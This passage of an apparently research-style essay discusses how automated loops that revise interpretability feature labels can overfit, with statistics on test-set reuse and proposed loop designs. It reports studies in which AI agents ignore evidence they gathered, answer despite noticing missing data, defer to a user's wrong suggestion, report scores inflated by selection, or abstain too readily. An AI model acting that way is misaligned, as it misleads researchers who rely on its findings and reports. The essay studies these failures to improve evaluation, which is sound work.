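These SAEs were only partly random. Staying "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also trained without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's random weights instead, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7. Label scores can therefore reveal some kinds of randomness, but not all.

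A different control would test for patching directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests shuffled labels as one comparison, and a research team could also shuffle a feature's activations among the texts before running the loop. Suppose revision raises a label's agreement with the known cases from 60% to 90% on the real data, and from 50% to 80% on the shuffled data. Since the loop gained 30 points even with no pattern to find, the same gain on the real data is not evidence of a better label.

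### Two meanings or one patch

Polysemantic features make this distinction harder to draw, because a true label for one may be an odd list. In "stringed instruments or archery", "archery" could be a real second trigger or a patch. The two items could also share a single property that the label doesn't name, as in the vertical rails example.

Polysemantic neurons are common, so a description that lists unrelated concepts may be accurate. Mu and Andreas's figure of 31% covers only the strongest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues considered every activation range, they judged about 85% of neurons polysemantic, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

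InterpAgent classifies a feature as polysemantic if several labels with different meanings receive comparable support, as it did for the feature with the label about pharmacology and geometry. But labels can also score about the same because none of them fits. If the feature really has two meanings, each label should cover some texts that activate the feature and that the other label misses, which a researcher can check directly.

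Four tests can help to separate the possibilities.

| Test | Two real meanings | One unnamed property | A patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try new cases | Varied examples of both subjects activate the feature | Examples of neither subject activate it if they have the property | Only close copies of the original failure fit the added clause |
| Trace the mechanism | Different earlier features drive each meaning | The same earlier features drive both | No consistent cause matches the added clause |
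| Check the effect on the output | New examples of either subject change the output through the feature | Anything with the property does so | New examples of the added subject do not |
| Split the feature | The two subjects separate | They stay together | The added subject does not form a group |

Trying a description on new cases is the easiest test and the best way to detect patches. For the neuron with the formula about cradles, buses and fire escapes, the new cases could include prison bars and a cradle with solid sides. If the bars activate the neuron and the solid cradle does not, "rails" is a better description than the list. New cases are less useful for deciding whether a neuron has two meanings or responds to one unnamed property, because someone has to guess the property before testing it.

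Tracing the mechanism does not require such a guess, but it may not give a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour. Researchers have found many incompatible circuits that explain a behaviour equally well, even after keeping only the smallest ones. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot always decide between explanations, and the paper recommends more varied interventions.

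A neuron's effect on the network's output can show that an odd clause in its description is real. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that supports the classification "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's output changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this error on the same picture, so the link seems to be specific to this one. A reader who saw only the formula might have dismissed the igloos as a patch. However, Mu and Andreas chose their examples by hand, so they do not show how often such clauses are real.

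Splitting the feature with a larger SAE could replace an awkward label with two clear ones. It would not prove that the feature had two meanings, because a larger SAE may also divide a single concept into narrower ones. SAEs can also miss most of the true features in their data. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial data with known features that varied widely in frequency. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although all of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data. If a split produces two features, each still needs its own label and tests.

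Sometimes several labels pass every test a team has the resources to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of picking one arbitrarily. For SAGE's feature, a database could store both the list of three words and the rule about tokens, and note that testing "filmstrip" would help decide between them.

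## Testing a revision on cases that did not shape it

A test case is independent of a revision if it played no part in writing the revision, choosing it over other versions or deciding when to stop. For example, "filmstrip" would be a good test of SAGE's label for the "Darmstadt" feature because, judging by the published label, SAGE never tried it. The label already lists "hamster" as an exception, so that word would be a poor test. Measurements made before the revision can still be independent if they had no role in it, but this excludes close copies of cases that the revision loop used.

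### How a loop loses its independent cases

In many loops, the same model writes the label and the tests, so anything missing from one may also be missing from the other. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, InterpAgent, works this way by default.

Using a second company's model as the judge helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. In Haklay and colleagues' study, Claude had memorised a published circuit, and GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised it. Claude's output during the analysis did not mention that the model recognised the task. Two such models may agree because both are repeating the same paper.

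A test is also no longer independent if it scores a revision on the same cases that guided it. A loop that adds an exception to the label for each failure will produce a label that passes all of those cases, even if it is no better on new texts.

Choosing the best of several labels has a similar effect if the winning label is reported with the score used to choose it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this problem in two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both systems used test results to decide which experiments to report, though neither trained on the test data. They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak. InterpAgent also reports its winning label with the scores used to choose it, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe no separate set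 of cases for a final test.

Finally, a loop may stop because its search has stopped finding counterexamples. If 5% of the near misses that a model writes are counterexamples, a batch of 12 will contain none 54% of the time (0.95¹²), so one such batch is a weak reason to stop.

Stopping at a target score is also risky because a label can reach it by chance. InterpAgent's default instructions let it stop when a label is right on at least 80% of a round's 24 test cases and a critic model is sufficiently confident. A label that is right on 70% of such cases has an 11% chance of reaching the 80% target in one round. Over three rounds with new cases, it would reach the target at least once about 30% of the time, even if the revisions left its accuracy unchanged.

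### What 24 or 300 cases can show

Suppose a label is wrong on a share p of texts. The chance that it gets n random texts right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 24 fresh cases and no counterexample, the error rate could still be about 12%, compared with about 1% for 300 cases.

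Choosing the label with the highest score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a loop writes five labels, each right on 70% of texts, and scores each one independently on 24 cases. The number of correct predictions per label averages 24 × 0.7 = 16.8, with a standard deviation of √(24 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.24. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring label will therefore get about 16.8 + 1.16 × 2.24 = 19.4 out of 24, or 81%, although its true accuracy is 70%, the same as the others.

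If we test the winner on 24 new cases, its score will on average fall back to 70%. Larger samples reduce this inflation. With 300 cases per label, the best score would be about 73%, while with ten, the number InterpAgent uses for its detection score, it would be about 86%. The inflation is also smaller when the labels are similar. If the five scores had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score on 24 cases would be inflated by about five points instead of 11.

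These figures hold only for the kind of text that the researchers sampled. A label with an error rate below 1% can also be useless. For example, if a feature is active on 0.1% of texts, the label "nothing activates this feature" is wrong only on those texts and would pass 300 random tests 74% of the time.

Researchers therefore need separate samples of texts that fit the label, texts that activate the feature, and near misses, with a separate limit for each. If they divide 24 cases into two groups of 12, the limit for each group rises to 22%.

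### Why a reused test set wears out

Researchers could instead hide one test set from the loop and reveal only the scores, but the scores can reveal which of the label's predictions are wrong. Suppose a label is right on 70 of 100 hidden texts, and each text contains a rare word that appears in none of the others. The loop picks one of these words and adds a clause to the label that reverses its prediction for any text containing that word. The loop keeps the clause if the score rises to 71 and drops it if the score falls to 69.

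After trying all 100 words, the loop has added 30 clauses to the label, which now has a perfect score. But on new texts containing those 30 words, the original label was right about 70% of the time, so the revised label is right only about 30% of the time.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study this problem as adaptive data analysis, where each step depends on earlier results from the same data. If researchers fix all their labels in advance, they can evaluate a great many of them on one test set, because the number of texts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. This guarantee fails once the scores influence which labels they test next.

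One solution is to limit how much information the loop gets from each test. Suppose that any label fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score. After ten yes-or-no replies, the loop could have received any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so there are at most 1,024 labels it could propose next. The chance that the proposed label's score is badly misleading is then at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. With ten whole-number scores between 0 and 100 instead, there would be about 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the same calculation would give no guarantee.

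SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues, returns only "pass" or "fail" and stops after a set number of failures. Twenty results with at most two failures can form only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 sequences, compared with about a million if any number of failures is allowed.

Their better-known method, Thresholdout, is a reusable holdout. The loop can study a training set freely but has no direct access to a second set, the holdout. For each label, Thresholdout does the following:

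1. It computes the label's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The loop learns only that the two scores are close.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of labels that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted labels grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limit and proposes a related method that covers a wider range of hypotheses. With this method, scientists would explore one set of data freely and confirm their findings on a second set before publication.

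For feature labels, these guarantees require a lot of data. Suppose a team wants scores for ten labels, all within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout then requires a holdout of about a million texts, even if none of the labels overfits. Ten fresh sets of 300 texts, or 3,000 in total, give the same guarantee, because the chance that any of the ten scores is off by more than ten points is at most 10 × 2e^(−2 × 300 × 0.1²), or about 5%.

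The theorem covers the worst case, so a real loop would probably need far fewer than a million texts. The loop that reverses predictions word by word is a deliberate attack, and a loop that proposes only sensible labels should overfit a test set more slowly. Still, new texts are usually easy enough to get that reusing a test set isn't worth the risk. Very rare features are an exception, because a team may have only a few dozen texts that activate them.

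### Whether agents look for refuting evidence

Independent cases are of little use if the model doesn't look for counterexamples or ignores the ones it finds. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested the search for counterexamples with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" and learns little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a "yes", but refutes the guess.

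Jhaveri and colleagues had 11 language models play 80 games each, with various rules and up to 45 tests per game. All 11 proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. The share of rules they found ranged from 6% to 73%. The researchers then tried two prompts. In the first, the models were told to test opposites, and in the second, to track both the rule and its complement. The six models that reasoned at length before answering found an average of 42% of the rules without these prompts and 56% across the two prompts. The other five averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

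Jhaveri and colleagues note that testing cases that fit a guess can refute it when the guess is broader than the true rule, although the rules in their games were mostly broad. Such tests are therefore useful for feature labels that are too broad. Finding what a label omits requires testing cases that do not fit it, which these models tended to avoid.

Agents may also fail to use the evidence they gather. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. The 26% figure is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to refute in some runs. The language model that classified the steps could also have missed revisions that an agent never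 wrote down.

In the study, the scaffold, which is the software that prompts the model and runs its tools, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, so redesigning the loop may not help much. However, Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, neither designed to make an agent test its hypotheses. The three models they used, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, are also no longer the strongest.

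Newer models vary widely in how much a user's wrong suggestion affects their accuracy. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events and a small set of documents to search. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 to 34 for four other models. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

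The models failed in different ways. Luna's searches turned up the opposing documents much less often, whereas MiniMax M2.5 usually opened them but often still gave the wrong answer. Telling the models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. In a setup closer to a revision loop, where the agent came up with the initial hypothesis, the effects were smaller and less consistent, so some of the damage may come from deferring to the user.

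Agents can also notice a problem and not act on it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited biological datasets to remove the evidence for the correct answer or make it support a different answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still chose it as "the only option left". Claude agents answered 95% of 18 questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were correct and also changed appropriately after both kinds of edit.

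### A loop that resists patching

These results suggest designing a loop that does not rely on the model to abandon its own label. Published systems already use many parts of such a loop, but none of these studies tests the whole loop.

Before the loop starts, the researchers reserve a final test set, for example 300 texts that activate the feature and 300 near misses. They keep the results on these texts out of the loop and don't look at them until the loop ends.

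The loop then generates several rival labels that fit the known examples but make different predictions about other inputs, such as "stringed instruments, except banjos" and "stringed instruments in concert music". Evidence that rival labels help is mixed. Haklay and colleagues' agent considered three to five hypotheses in each round but did no better than a one-shot baseline. In Jhaveri and colleagues' games, tracking two complementary rules helped the models that reasoned at length and hurt the others.

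A judge records what each label predicts for each test text before anyone measures the activations, to guard against monster-barring. None of these studies measures whether recording predictions first improves the labels.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the closest existing system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which was built for materials science. An agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, and can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported if the probability is 0.8 or above, mark it as refuted if the probability is 0.2 or below, or shelve it with a reason. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas the agent with the protocol regularly updated its beliefs based on evidence. The comparison used three runs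 of each agent and measured behaviour, not accuracy.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also report that every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended up as supported. The agent may have judged these hypotheses well, or it may not have tested them hard enough. Outsiders can't tell which from a log, but a log does help them find mistakes. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in automated research, it was 51% accurate when given only the final paper and 74% accurate when also given the logs and code.

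A separate model should write the tests, without seeing the loop's history or knowing which label is ahead. The evidence for this is indirect. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that had made no progress. Qwen3-Next then switched to a better strategy in only 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral record. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 points. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the tester probably needs to start without the record.

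Hiding names may also help. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. When a model compares two labels, researchers could likewise replace the wording with "label A" and "label B" and provide only each label's recorded predictions, so that a familiar phrase has no advantage.

Each round tests the revised label on new cases. Old failures are kept on file, and later labels must fit them too, but fitting them does not count in a label's favor. The argument for this step comes from the mathematics of reused test sets and from program repair, where many revised patches passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. InterpAgent's instructions call for new test cases in each round, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not compare this with reusing the old ones.

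The loop also penalizes added clauses, much as description-length methods do. Suppose an irrelevant clause reverses ten predictions, and the old label is right on 70% of such texts. The clause will fix more errors than it causes about 5% of the time, so a loop that tries 20 such clauses will probably accept at least one. If the penalty requires a clause to fix at least three more errors than it causes, the chance falls to about 1% per clause. The loop should count these errors on fresh cases, because keeping program patches short did not by itself stop them from overfitting.

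At the end, the researchers choose one revised label and compare it with the original on the final set. Only texts on which the two labels give different predictions can show which is more accurate. If there are 20 such texts and the revision is right on 15, the result is fairly convincing, because two equally good labels would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the researchers revise the label again after seeing this result, they need a new final set. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent similarly tested its final rules on compounds it had not examined when it formed them.

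The loop must also be allowed to report that it found no adequate explanation, judged by a standard set in advance. Zhang and Li found that an option to abstain helps prevent answers that ignore missing evidence, but is not enough on its own. Some models also abstain too readily. When the first page of search results contained conflicting documents, GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of Xiao and Yu's trials, and Opus 5 in 3%. Researchers should therefore first run the loop on artificial features with known labels, to measure how often it reports no adequate explanation when one exists.
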